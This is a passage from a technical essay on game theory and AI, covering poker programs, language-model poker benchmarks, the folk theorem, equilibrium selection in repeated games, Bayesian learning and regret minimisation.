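
### Winning without knowing the opponent

These programs did not need to work out what kind of person they were playing in order to succeed. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) observe in *AlphaExploitem* that the leading poker programs ignore everything the opponent did in earlier hands. Libratus did not need to model the professionals it faced, even though they spent their evenings studying its play.

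Polaris is a partial exception, because it could switch among several prepared strategies during a match. Libratus also computed better replies each night to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most often that day. This only filled gaps in its own strategy, and it did not predict or exploit how a particular professional would play.

After a large bet, a program estimates how likely the opponent is to hold various hands. It assumes the opponent plays soundly and ignores whether this particular one is timid, tired or fond of bluffing. The guarantee holds even if that assumption is wrong, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against opponents who do not play one.

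A heads-up poker program can do without both halves of social reasoning. It doesn't need to predict what the other player will do, and reaching and keeping an arrangement has no purpose in the game. We can therefore learn little from victories over professionals about how a program would do when cooperation benefits both players. A program that secures its maximin payoff in every round is unbeatable in heads-up poker, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would always defect, earning 0.20 a round even with a partner who was willing to cooperate for 0.60. This fits the poor ranking of regret-minimizing programs in Crandall and colleagues' comparison.

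### But good players exploit weak ones

Many poker players would object that avoiding losses is not enough. Strong players make much of their money by noticing weaker players' mistakes, and a program that ignores its opponents gives up this income.

The game in the table shows that the objection is correct. Suppose the column player picks left 60 percent of the time instead of 40. A row player who plays the equilibrium strategy still earns 0.2, because that strategy earns the same against either column. A row player who notices the mistake and always picks the top row earns 0.8.

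In some games, a player using an equilibrium strategy can profit from some of an opponent's mistakes without looking for them. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) distinguish expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. A player makes an expected-value mistake by choosing an action that loses money against a perfect opponent, such as folding a very strong hand, and a frequency mistake by choosing reasonable actions too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, every mistake is a frequency mistake, so a player who always picks rock breaks even against a perfect opponent and loses every round to one who notices the pattern. Poker is so complicated that people constantly make expected-value mistakes, which cost them money even against an equilibrium player who doesn't notice them.

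Murgoci and colleagues measured how much a poker program can gain by adapting to its opponent. They trained AlphaExploitem against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed opponents, and gave it a record of every earlier hand with the same opponent. Against the flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em, a toy game slightly larger than Kuhn poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained without the flawed opponents or the record. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. AlphaExploitem did almost as well against flawed opponents it had not met in training as against those it had, and its results against opponents that played an equilibrium did not get worse. When the researchers hid the record, its winnings fell by about half.

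These gains are substantial, but the games were tiny and most of the opponents were simple programs that followed one flawed strategy throughout. Ganzfried and colleagues give two reasons why exploitation is harder in a large game against a capable opponent. A match contains few hands compared with the number of possible situations, so a player sees too little to be sure of a pattern. An opponent can also fake a weakness and then punish the player who tries to exploit it.

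In the small game, a row player who picks the top row 50 percent of the time instead of 40 percent earns 0.3 instead of 0.2 against the opponent who favors left, but the amount the row player can guarantee falls from 0.2 to 0. If the row player always picks the top row, the column player can switch to right and win 1 a round. The column player loses nothing by favoring left to set this trap, because a row player who is still using the equilibrium strategy earns 0.2 whichever column is picked.

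Whether equilibrium play is enough therefore depends on the goal. It is enough to avoid losing to anyone, and it was enough to beat four of the best heads-up players in the world because they made mistakes that lowered their expected winnings. But it doesn't win the most from a table of beginners. That requires a model of the opponent, which involves only the predictive part of social reasoning. The player has to find a pattern in the opponent's play before the opponent changes it, but doesn't need the opponent's trust.

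### Language models at the poker table

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about poker, but unlike Libratus, they compute no equilibrium unless somebody adds a tool. The best test of them in 2026 is the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, in which models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium during play. In 2022, this program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction for luck made these about as informative as 50,000 uncorrected hands.

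Li and colleagues later tested newer models against the same opponent, with and without a set of expert rules that they call PokerSkill. These are some of the results from the two studies, with the margins of error that the studies report:

| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | 5.7 ± 2.1 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | 13.2 ± 1.9 |
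| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 |
| Slumbot | 19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folding when possible | 64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 ± 25.6 |

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, which lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding. The best models of spring 2026 lost slightly less than a former champion program. Stronger models have come out since then and may well do better.

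These models are harder to compare with people. Provost and colleagues write that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but that is against other people. Libratus won 14.7 from four elite professionals, so losing 13 or 16 to GTO Wizard AI is not obviously worse than their result. But Libratus and GTO Wizard AI are different programs, and the benchmark includes no human players.

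A small loss on this benchmark also doesn't mean a model is hard to exploit. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it leaves mistakes in how often they take each action largely unpunished. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 reraised opening raises only with its very best hands. An opponent who noticed this could fold almost everything to those reraises. The researchers also found more basic errors. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 percent of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

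In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) suggest why reading about poker does not teach a model to play an equilibrium. People who write about a hand usually explain why one action was right. In equilibrium, a player often has to vary between two actions with the same hand, in proportions that depend on all the other hands the player might have held. For example, a player may bluff with a weak hand because otherwise the opponent would know that every bet meant a strong one. Forum posts and coaching advice rarely explain these proportions.

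Both the rules and the model contribute to PokerSkill's results. Experienced players wrote the rules, which describe the situation to the model, supply relevant advice, and usually narrow the options to a few reasonable ones. The model then picks one. GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 13.2 on their own but only 5.7 together, a difference chance would not easily produce.

The evidence is weaker for the other models. Claude Opus 4.7's loss fell from 17.0 to 8.7, but the second figure has a margin of error of 6.4, so the improvement could be due to luck. For the same reason, it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.7 with the rules plays better than the rules alone. The version without a language model was also a weak competitor because it took the first option on its list, and a slightly better way of choosing might have closed some of the gap. PokerSkill consults no solver (a program that computes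 equilibrium strategies) during play, but it draws on years of studying what solvers recommend.

Other systems rely more on a solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first tested older models on their own in two simpler games, with 100 hands for each pairing. All the models lost to programs based on CFR. They relied on rules of thumb, misjudged the strength of their hands, and sometimes reasoned their way to one action and then took another. Training on examples of expert reasoning improved the models' explanations more than their play. Dai and colleagues then trained a model to query a solver for the right action and explain the answer. Such a system can play very well, but its results are evidence about the solver.

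Wang, Beardsell and colleagues turned more than 250 million solver decisions into short written rules. With these rules, the models' most likely action matched the solver's 76.1 percent of the time, up from 57.2 percent. But the rules partly depend on the solver's estimates of each option's value in the current situation. The study also measured agreement with the solver, not winnings.

Models can look much better when they play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and was the only model to beat every opponent. To test whether models could adapt, the researchers divided each match into blocks of 100 hands, showed the models every earlier hand in the block, and revealed both players' cards after each hand. They also told the models to play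 an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it to exploit an opponent.

Grok 4 came third in this tournament, winning 27.1. It had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings but won heavily against weak models, especially GPT-5 mini. Against GTO Wizard AI, it lost about as much as a player who folds whenever possible. Claude Opus 4.5 won less in the tournament, at 17.6, but lost only 22.3 to GTO Wizard AI. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different instructions and amounts of chips, but it suggests that a model can rank high by beating weak opponents with a strategy that would lose badly to a sound opponent.

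In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to directly measure how well language models read their opponents, partly by having other models judge the players' written reasoning. Seven models shared a table for 1,000 hands. Grok 4 scored highest at reading opponents, but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips. Luck could account for much of the difference over so few hands, and the guarantees of equilibrium play in two-player poker do not hold at a seven-player table.

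A language model's success in one two-player zero-sum game does not even predict its success in another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play both poker and chess. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but eighth out of ten at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 came fourth at poker and close to last at chess. Student of Games did well at both because its designers built it around a property that the two games share, whereas a language model's skill at each appears to depend on what it happened to learn about that game.

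## Why repeated general-sum games have no single right answer

A heads-up poker program can use one strategy, fixed before the match, that is safe against any opponent. A repeated general-sum game often has infinitely many equilibria with very different payoffs, and a strategy from one equilibrium may do badly with a partner who is following another.

### The folk theorem

The main result about these equilibria is the folk theorem, which depends on two things. The first is each player's minimum, the lowest average payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. With two players, this is the maximin payoff. The second is the set of feasible payoffs, which are all the average payoffs the players can reach by repeating one combination of moves or rotating among several.

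If a repeated game has no fixed end and the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than their minimum can be reached in a Nash equilibrium. In the examples here, patience is just δ, the chance of another round, because later rounds matter more when they are more likely to happen.

The proof is short. The players follow a schedule of moves that produces the chosen payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimum forever. Suppose a player earns v a round by following the schedule, could earn d once by departing from it, and would then earn p a round. Following the schedule is at least as good if

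v/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − p).

For permanent cooperation in the 2014 study's Prisoner's Dilemma, v is 0.60, d is 1.00 and p is 0.20, so the threshold is 0.40/0.80, or one half, as we found earlier for GRIM.

The same threat sustains many other arrangements. When payoffs vary from round to round, the condition has to hold in every round, including the one where departing is most tempting:

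| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0.20, 0.20 | Any |
| The two take turns defecting alone | 0.50, 0.50 | 25% |
| Both always cooperate | 0.60, 0.60 | 50% |
| Both cooperate, then both defect, and so on | 0.40, 0.40 | 71% |
| Player 2 always cooperates, player 1 cooperates every other round | 0.80, 0.30 | 84% |

Players need less patience to sustain turn-taking than permanent cooperation, although their payoffs are lower. A player whose turn it is to cooperate faces a defecting partner, so deviating would bring only 0.20 in that round, while keeping to the arrangement brings 1.00 in the next. The lopsided arrangement in the last row is also an equilibrium. Player 2 accepts 0.30 a round because refusing would bring 0.20.

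If we plot player 1's average payoff against player 2's, the payoffs that patient players can sustain fill a four-sided region. Its corners are (0.20, 0.20), (0.87, 0.20), (0.60, 0.60) and (0.20, 0.87). Near the second corner, player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates in just over a third of rounds, which leaves player 2 barely better off than if both always defected. All six compromises that S++ considers lie inside this region or on its edge. In a two-player zero-sum game, the corresponding region is a single point.

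### Threats that players would carry out

Players may not believe a threat to punish them forever if carrying it out would hurt the punisher. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, solved this with a punishment that nobody has a reason to abandon, in which the players respond to any departure by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. This threat can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it covers every point in the region where both players get more than 0.20, because mutual defection is the stage game's equilibrium and also gives each player their minimum.

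In some games, Friedman's threat is too weak. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses a game between a helper and a recipient:

| | Recipient works | Recipient shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Helper refuses | 1, −2 | −1, −3 |

Whatever the recipient does, the helper earns more by helping, and a recipient who is sure of help prefers to shirk. The only equilibrium of the stage game therefore pays both players 0. The helper would rather the recipient worked, but a working recipient gets −1, so returning to the stage-game equilibrium would reward shirking. The helper has to threaten to stop helping, which limits the recipient to at most −2. But the helper loses 1 point in each round it refuses to help, and the recipient may doubt that it will carry out the threat.

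The equilibrium that Kang describes adds a second threat. If the recipient shirks, the helper refuses to help from then on and the recipient works, so the helper gets 1 point per round and the recipient gets −2. If the helper relents, the recipient shirks forever and the helper gets 0. A helper who relents gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round. Both threats are worth carrying out if the chance of another round is at least one half.

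Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that if two players are patient enough, credible threats can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the other can force on them. If either player deviates from the agreed play, each holds the other's payoff down for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original arrangement. If either stops punishing early, the punishment starts again.

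With three or more players, the result also requires that the players be able to reward one person without rewarding everyone. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which three players get 1 each if they all make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but then they also get 0. No equilibrium with credible threats gives the players less than 1/4 on average, which is what they would get by choosing at random.

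A known last round does not reliably reduce the number of equilibria either. Two players who are certain of each other's rationality will defect throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that if each player sees even a small chance that the other is irrational in a particular way, a long two-player game can again have equilibria close to any point in the region. Which point depends on the kind of irrationality the players consider possible.

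### Two sensible players who never meet

In the Battle of the Sexes described earlier, each player earns 10 when both attend that player's favorite event, 7 when both attend the other's, and nothing when they go to different events. Alternating between football and ballet is an equilibrium that gives each player an average of 8.5 a round.

Suppose both players switch between football and ballet every round, but one starts with football and the other with ballet. They never meet, so they earn nothing, however long the game lasts. Neither strategy is foolish, since either player would have averaged 8.5 per round with a partner who started with the same event.

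Their strategies also earn less than either player could have guaranteed. The player who prefers football can go there at random 41 percent of the time and average at least 4.1, whatever the partner does. An equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to the other strategy in the same equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine how well it does with any other partner. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

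Two players who are both willing to cooperate can still fail if they expect different arrangements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 might expect the players to take turns defecting, starting with itself, while player 2 follows GRIM and expects permanent cooperation. In the first round, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 2 takes this as a betrayal and defects from then on. Player 1 cooperates in the second round because it expects player 2 to defect, but when player 2 defects again in the third, player 1 begins to punish as well. Both wanted an arrangement worth at least 0.50 a round, but they end up with 0.20.

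Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues identify this as a weakness of programs that compute a desirable equilibrium strategy and play it. These programs can do very well when their assumptions about the partner are right, but with so many equilibria, those assumptions are often wrong.

### Finding an equilibrium is easier than agreeing on one

The difficulty in poker was computational, and finding an equilibrium is also computationally hard in general-sum games that players meet only once. The problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Nobody knows a method of finding equilibria that stays practical as these games grow, and a fast one would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) notes that it is widely believed no such method exists.

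*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts how researchers proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard, first for four or more players, then for three, and finally for two. The two-player problem remains hard even if every payoff is 1 or −1.

Repetition makes the two-player problem much easier. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into an algorithm. It first computes the lowest payoff to which each player can hold the other. This requires solving two-player zero-sum games in which one player tries only to minimize the other's payoff, and computers can solve these efficiently. The algorithm then combines a schedule of moves that gives both players at least these payoffs with a threat to punish departures from it. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff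 table, and it applies to players who care about their long-run average payoff.

The algorithm works mainly because players can threaten to punish each other. In a single round, each player's move has to be a best reply to the other's. In a repeated game, the threat of punishment can hold players to almost any moves that give both of them high enough payoffs.

An algorithm can therefore compute an equilibrium for two players when the payoff table is of manageable size, but that equilibrium is one of many. Two copies of the same program will compute the same one and cooperate at once, but a person may have a different arrangement in mind. A faster computer would not help, because the program lacks information about its partner.

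With three or more players, equilibria can also be hard to compute. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is as hard as finding one of a single-round game with two. The proof takes any two-player game and adds a third player, the "kibitzer" (an onlooker who gives unwanted advice). In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the other players and names an action that player could have taken. If that action would have earned more in the original game than the one the player chose, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. These payments are the only payoffs.

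Each of the three players can guarantee an average of at least 0, and their payoffs add up to 0, so in any equilibrium they all average exactly 0. But the kibitzer can average more than 0 whenever one of the two original players could have done better with another action. The two players can prevent this only by playing an equilibrium of their original game. Anyone who could quickly find an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game could therefore use it to solve the original one.

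Littman and Stone's method for two players also fails at an earlier step when there are more players. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) explains that computing a player's minimum is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Two punishers who randomize separately are harder to analyze than a single opponent.

These are worst-case results. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that computers can often solve such games quickly in practice, and that the problem becomes easy if the punishers can coordinate their random choices. They then act as one opponent, which makes the problem two-player and zero-sum again. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) shows that players with limited computing power can coordinate this way by encrypting their plans, which the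 punished player cannot decode. Even then, the players have found only one equilibrium, and they still have to agree to play it.

### What learning can promise

Players who cannot agree in advance might still learn what their partner is doing. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule after each round, and always choose what is best given those beliefs. If the beliefs do not rule out what the others are really doing, the players eventually predict one another accurately. Since each responds optimally, their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

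To see how this works, suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that the partner either follows GRIM or always defects. With a 90 percent chance of another round, these are a player's expected total earnings:

| | Partner follows GRIM | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate at first, and continue if the partner does | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Always defect | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Cooperating is the better choice if the player thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the other follows GRIM. Two players whose estimates are above that figure both cooperate in the first round, conclude that the other follows GRIM, and keep cooperating. Two players whose estimates are below it both defect, conclude that the other always defects, and keep defecting. Both pairs learn correctly, but the cooperating pair earns three times as much. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem ensures that such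 players reach an equilibrium, but their initial beliefs determine which one.

The example also depends on a convenient choice of beliefs, because the best strategies are the ones the players had considered. But Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that in many repeated games, if players hold beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense and respond optimally to them, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

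This can happen if each player instead believes that the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. Both strategies begin by cooperating, so a player can tell them apart only by defecting. If the partner retaliates, the player can return to cooperation having lost little. If not, the player can defect profitably forever. With the payoffs above, the test is worthwhile if the player thinks the chance that the partner always cooperates is more than about 4 percent. Two such players both defect in the first round, although each was sure the other would cooperate. They can then no longer use their beliefs to predict what comes next.

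Norman (2022) replied in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the strategies a partner would choose when playing optimally, rather than every possible strategy. This is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, though not in all games.

Kang extended this line of work to language models, which do not reliably choose the best action given their beliefs. Kang instead assumes that a model samples one possible strategy for its partner, according to the probability it assigns each one, and plays the best reply to that strategy. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the model's expected payoff falls short of the best available under its beliefs by at most the probability that two such samples would differ. If the model assigns one strategy a 90 percent chance and another 10 percent, it loses at most 1 − 0.9²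 − 0.1², or 0.18. At 99 percent and 1 percent, it loses at most 0.02. The model's play therefore comes close to optimal as the probability it assigns to one strategy approaches 1, and Kang proves that two such models eventually play almost as they would in some equilibrium.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The model's list of possible strategies has to be finite and include the partner's real one, and play has to reveal every difference that matters. The theorem also does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors, and the result it guarantees "eventually" may take much longer to appear than a real relationship lasts.

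Kang then tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, with copies of itself in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and the helper's game. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and there were 20 matches for each game and method. In one method, the model simply chose an action, with its usual reasoning switched off. In another, it predicted the partner's next move before choosing, as GPT-4 had done in the experiments by Akata and colleagues. In the third, it guessed the partner's whole strategy, and a planning procedure simulated possible replies over future rounds. Kang scored the moves in rounds 190 to 200 in two ways, in separate experiments:

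| Method | Moves that fit some equilibrium | Moves that fit a specified cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in all five games |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% in all five games | 0% in all five games |
| Guess the strategy, then plan | 100% in all five games | 99.5% to 100% |

Agents can score perfectly in the middle column without ever cooperating, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A study that reports only whether AI agents reach equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether they can sustain an arrangement that benefits both. Kang's theory also explains why predicting the next move is not enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to any predicted move is to defect, so a player has to consider later rounds to see any reason to cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply is to go where the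 partner is going. This fits Akata and colleagues' finding that making predictions helped GPT-4 much more in the Battle of the Sexes than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The planning method's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of social reasoning than they look. For the cooperative test, Kang told the models which arrangement to aim for and to expect the partner to follow it. All three methods got this help, so the comparison does show that planning matters. But Kang had already chosen the equilibrium, and the models only had to carry it out with a copy of themselves. When they also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the planning method's scores fell to between 73 and 79 percent, and the other methods scored 15 percent or less.

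### What conventions, fairness and talk add

People often solve the selection problem with information that is not in the payoff table. For example, a couple who always lets the older partner choose first will end up in the same place. Letting the younger partner choose first would work just as well, as long as both of them knew the convention.

A convention can also help players recover from a bad start. Suppose both players in the Battle of the Sexes choose at random until they meet, and take turns from then on. They have an even chance of meeting in each random round, so on average they miss each other only once. This also works with a partner who is already taking turns, because the player choosing at random will soon match the partner's choice and can alternate with them from there. It works less well with a partner who insists on football every time, since the two meet in only half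 the rounds.

Fairness is a natural guide when players have no convention, but people can disagree about what is fair. Suppose two players can each try to take a prize in every round, and neither gets it if both try. The prize is worth 10 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. If they take equal turns, they average 5 and 2.5 per round. If they want equal earnings, player 1 should take the prize a third of the time, and each will average about 3.3. If they want the largest total, player 1 should take it nearly always. Patient players can sustain any of these arrangements, and each player could sincerely regard the other's proposal as unfair.

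Taking equal turns is also the Nash bargaining solution of this game, which Crandall and colleagues counted as mutual cooperation. By that measure, two people who had settled on equal earnings would count as failing to cooperate some of the time. These standards agree in symmetric games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes such games easier to settle than many others.

Talk lets players compare their expectations before they act. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who announces "football first" has no reason to lie, because going to the ballet instead would probably mean going alone. A promise to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is much less credible, because even a player who plans to defect wants the partner to believe it. In the repeated game, the partner can learn from the promise which equilibrium to expect, and a patient player then has a reason to keep it.

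The message does not have to be fully convincing. With the GPT-5.2 experiment's payoffs and 80 percent chance of another round, a player who thinks the partner either follows GRIM or always defects should cooperate if they believe the chance of GRIM is above about 27 percent. A short conversation might easily move a doubtful player past that point, which may partly explain why a single conversation made people so much more cooperative in that experiment.

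Talk doesn't eliminate any of the equilibria, however. Messages aren't binding, so two players who ignore them and always defect are still in equilibrium. Players can also announce conflicting plans. If one says "football first" and the other says "ballet first", each knows what the other wants, but they still need some way to decide who gives in.

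## Why regret minimisation and self-play lose their guarantees

Poker programs learn by playing against copies of themselves and reducing their regret. The same method also brings regret close to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But outside two-player zero-sum games, a player with almost no regret may earn far less than it could have, and a strategy that does well against copies of itself may do badly with other players.

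### Regret leaves out the partner's reactions

A player's regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned if the partner had made the same moves. Researchers call this external regret to distinguish it from other kinds. Suppose a player meets a tit-for-tat partner for 100 rounds of the 2014 study's Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Player's strategy | Points earned | Points for always defecting against the same partner moves | Regret per round |
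|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60.0 | 100.0 | 0.40 |
| Always defect | 20.8 | 20.8 | 0 |

The cooperator's partner plays tit-for-tat and cooperates in all 100 rounds. Defecting against those 100 moves would have earned 100 points, but no player could have earned them, because tit-for-tat stops cooperating after the first defection. The defector has no regret, even though it earns 1.00 in the first round and only 0.20 in every later round.

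The problem arises against opponents other than tit-for-tat too. Whenever a player cooperates, defecting would have earned at least 0.20 more in that round, so a player whose regret averages 0.01 a round cannot have cooperated in more than 5 percent of rounds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* points out that two players who both minimize external regret end up defecting and earning 0.20 each.

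Low regret guarantees a player close to the maximin payoff in any two-player game, even if the partner reacts to the player's moves. This payoff is enough in heads-up poker, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is only 0.20 a round.

### Policy regret and what it costs

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure called policy regret, which takes the partner's reactions into account. For a player who makes the moves aₜ while the partner makes the moves bₜ, the two measures are

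external regret = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

policy regret = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where bₜ(a) is what the partner would have done in round t if the player had chosen a in every round. With tit-for-tat, always cooperating has no policy regret, and always defecting has 60 − 20.8 = 39.2 points over 100 rounds.

Policy regret is harder to reduce, because a player never sees how the partner would have reacted to a different move. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep it low with every possible partner, since some partners never forget. For example, one partner might follow GRIM, while another cooperates forever if the player defects on the first move and defects forever if the player cooperates. A player who doesn't know which partner it has can't choose a safe first move.

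If the partner remembers only the last m rounds, the player can learn by repeating each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and judging it by its average payoff. The partner then has time to settle into a reaction, but the player learns about only one action per batch. Over T rounds, policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where R(J) is the algorithm's bound on external regret over J rounds. For Exp3, a standard algorithm for players who see only their own payoffs, R(J) is about 3.1√J with two actions. If the partner remembers one round and the match lasts 1,000 rounds, the best batch length is 7 and the bound is about 410 points, or 0.41 a round. A player could defect against tit-for-tat for the whole match without exceeding it. This is a worst-case bound, and learning may be faster in practice, but the people in these experiments played only about 50 rounds.

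Forgiving early mistakes makes the goal easier to reach. Loftin and Oliehoek do this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) with "open-ended regret", which compares a player's payoff with what some strategy could guarantee from any point in the match, however badly the player had begun. A player who keeps defecting against tit-for-tat has an open-ended regret of 0.40 a round, because returning to cooperation would soon raise the payoff from 0.20 to 0.60. Against GRIM the same player has no open-ended regret, because after one defection no strategy can earn more than 0.20 a round.

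Policy regret can also be low when a player does poorly, because it compares the player only with fixed actions. GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of 85 by never taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes, but its policy regret was zero because no single choice repeated ten times would have earned more than 50. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* proposes a version that also compares the player with strategies that respond to earlier rounds. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure. But to learn, the players must gradually forget the distant past, and the guarantee for one of the proposed algorithms weakens quickly as the history it tracks gets longer. A two-by-two game already has 4⁶, or 4,096, possible histories of six rounds.

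The two kinds of regret can even conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment where the payoff depends on the player's previous two actions. If they were different, the player earns nothing. If they were the same, the player earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. A player who never switches earns 1/2 a round, the most any strategy can sustain, but has high external regret because switching would have paid more in any given round. A player who alternates earns nothing but has no external regret, because no action would have earned anything in those rounds.

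They also prove that this conflict disappears when both players use regret-minimizing algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few moves, as Exp3 does. The two measures then agree because neither player reacts enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other, so two such players still end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How regret minimizers ranked in the 2018 comparison

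Three regret minimizers, Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and WMA, were among the 25 programs that Crandall and colleagues compared across the two-by-two games:

| Program | Rank by average payoff in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Average rank on all six measures |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| EEE | 11, 8, 7 | 9.1 |
| Exp3 | 19, 23, 11 | 17.2 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14, 19, 23 | 18.1 |
| WMA | 21, 21, 15 | 19.2 |
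| Random play | 24, 25, 25 | 24.4 |

The most informative comparison is between S++, EEE and Exp3, because all three chose among the same set of experts but used different rules to choose. S++ used its aspiration level, EEE mostly followed the expert with the highest past payoffs, and Exp3 minimized regret. Exp3 had the same good strategies available as the other two, but it did not settle on them often enough.

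Slow learning is part of the explanation, since Exp3 did much better in the longest matches. It can't be the whole explanation, because GIGA-WoLF's rank fell as the matches got longer. The rankings are what we would expect if ignoring the partner's reactions was the cause, but they don't prove it.

### What low regret leads to

The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium in heads-up poker works because the players' earnings cancel. In a general-sum game they don't, and low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of moves at random, with probabilities q that everyone knows, and tells each player their part. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one action in advance. For player 1, this means that

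Σ q(a₁, a₂) u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ Σ q(a₁, a₂) u₁(a₁′, a₂) for every action a₁′

and the same must hold for player 2. Players who minimize regret need no mediator. If we draw one of their past rounds at random, low regret means that no fixed action would have earned either of them much more on average.

This is a weak requirement. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives an example in which the mediator tells a player to use a plainly inferior action a quarter of the time. The player still agrees to follow all the instructions, because doing so earns 1.25 on average, while the best fixed action earns only 1.00.

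The moves in a coarse correlated equilibrium can also depend on one another, because the learners have been reacting to a shared history. To use one learner's strategy with new partners, a programmer has to separate it from that history, for example by keeping only how often it chose each action. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate the consequences with a game in which two players choose a or b and each earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two learners always match, on a in half the rounds and on b in the other half, so each earns 1 a round. Separated from the history, each strategy chooses a or b with equal probability, and two players who choose this way independently earn an average of 0.5 a round.

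Learning a single convention doesn't solve the problem. If one program learns in self-play to choose a and another learns to choose b, each earns 1 with its own copies, but they earn nothing together. MacQueen and Wright call such a drop vulnerability:

vulnerability = u(s, t) − min over t′ of u(s, t′)

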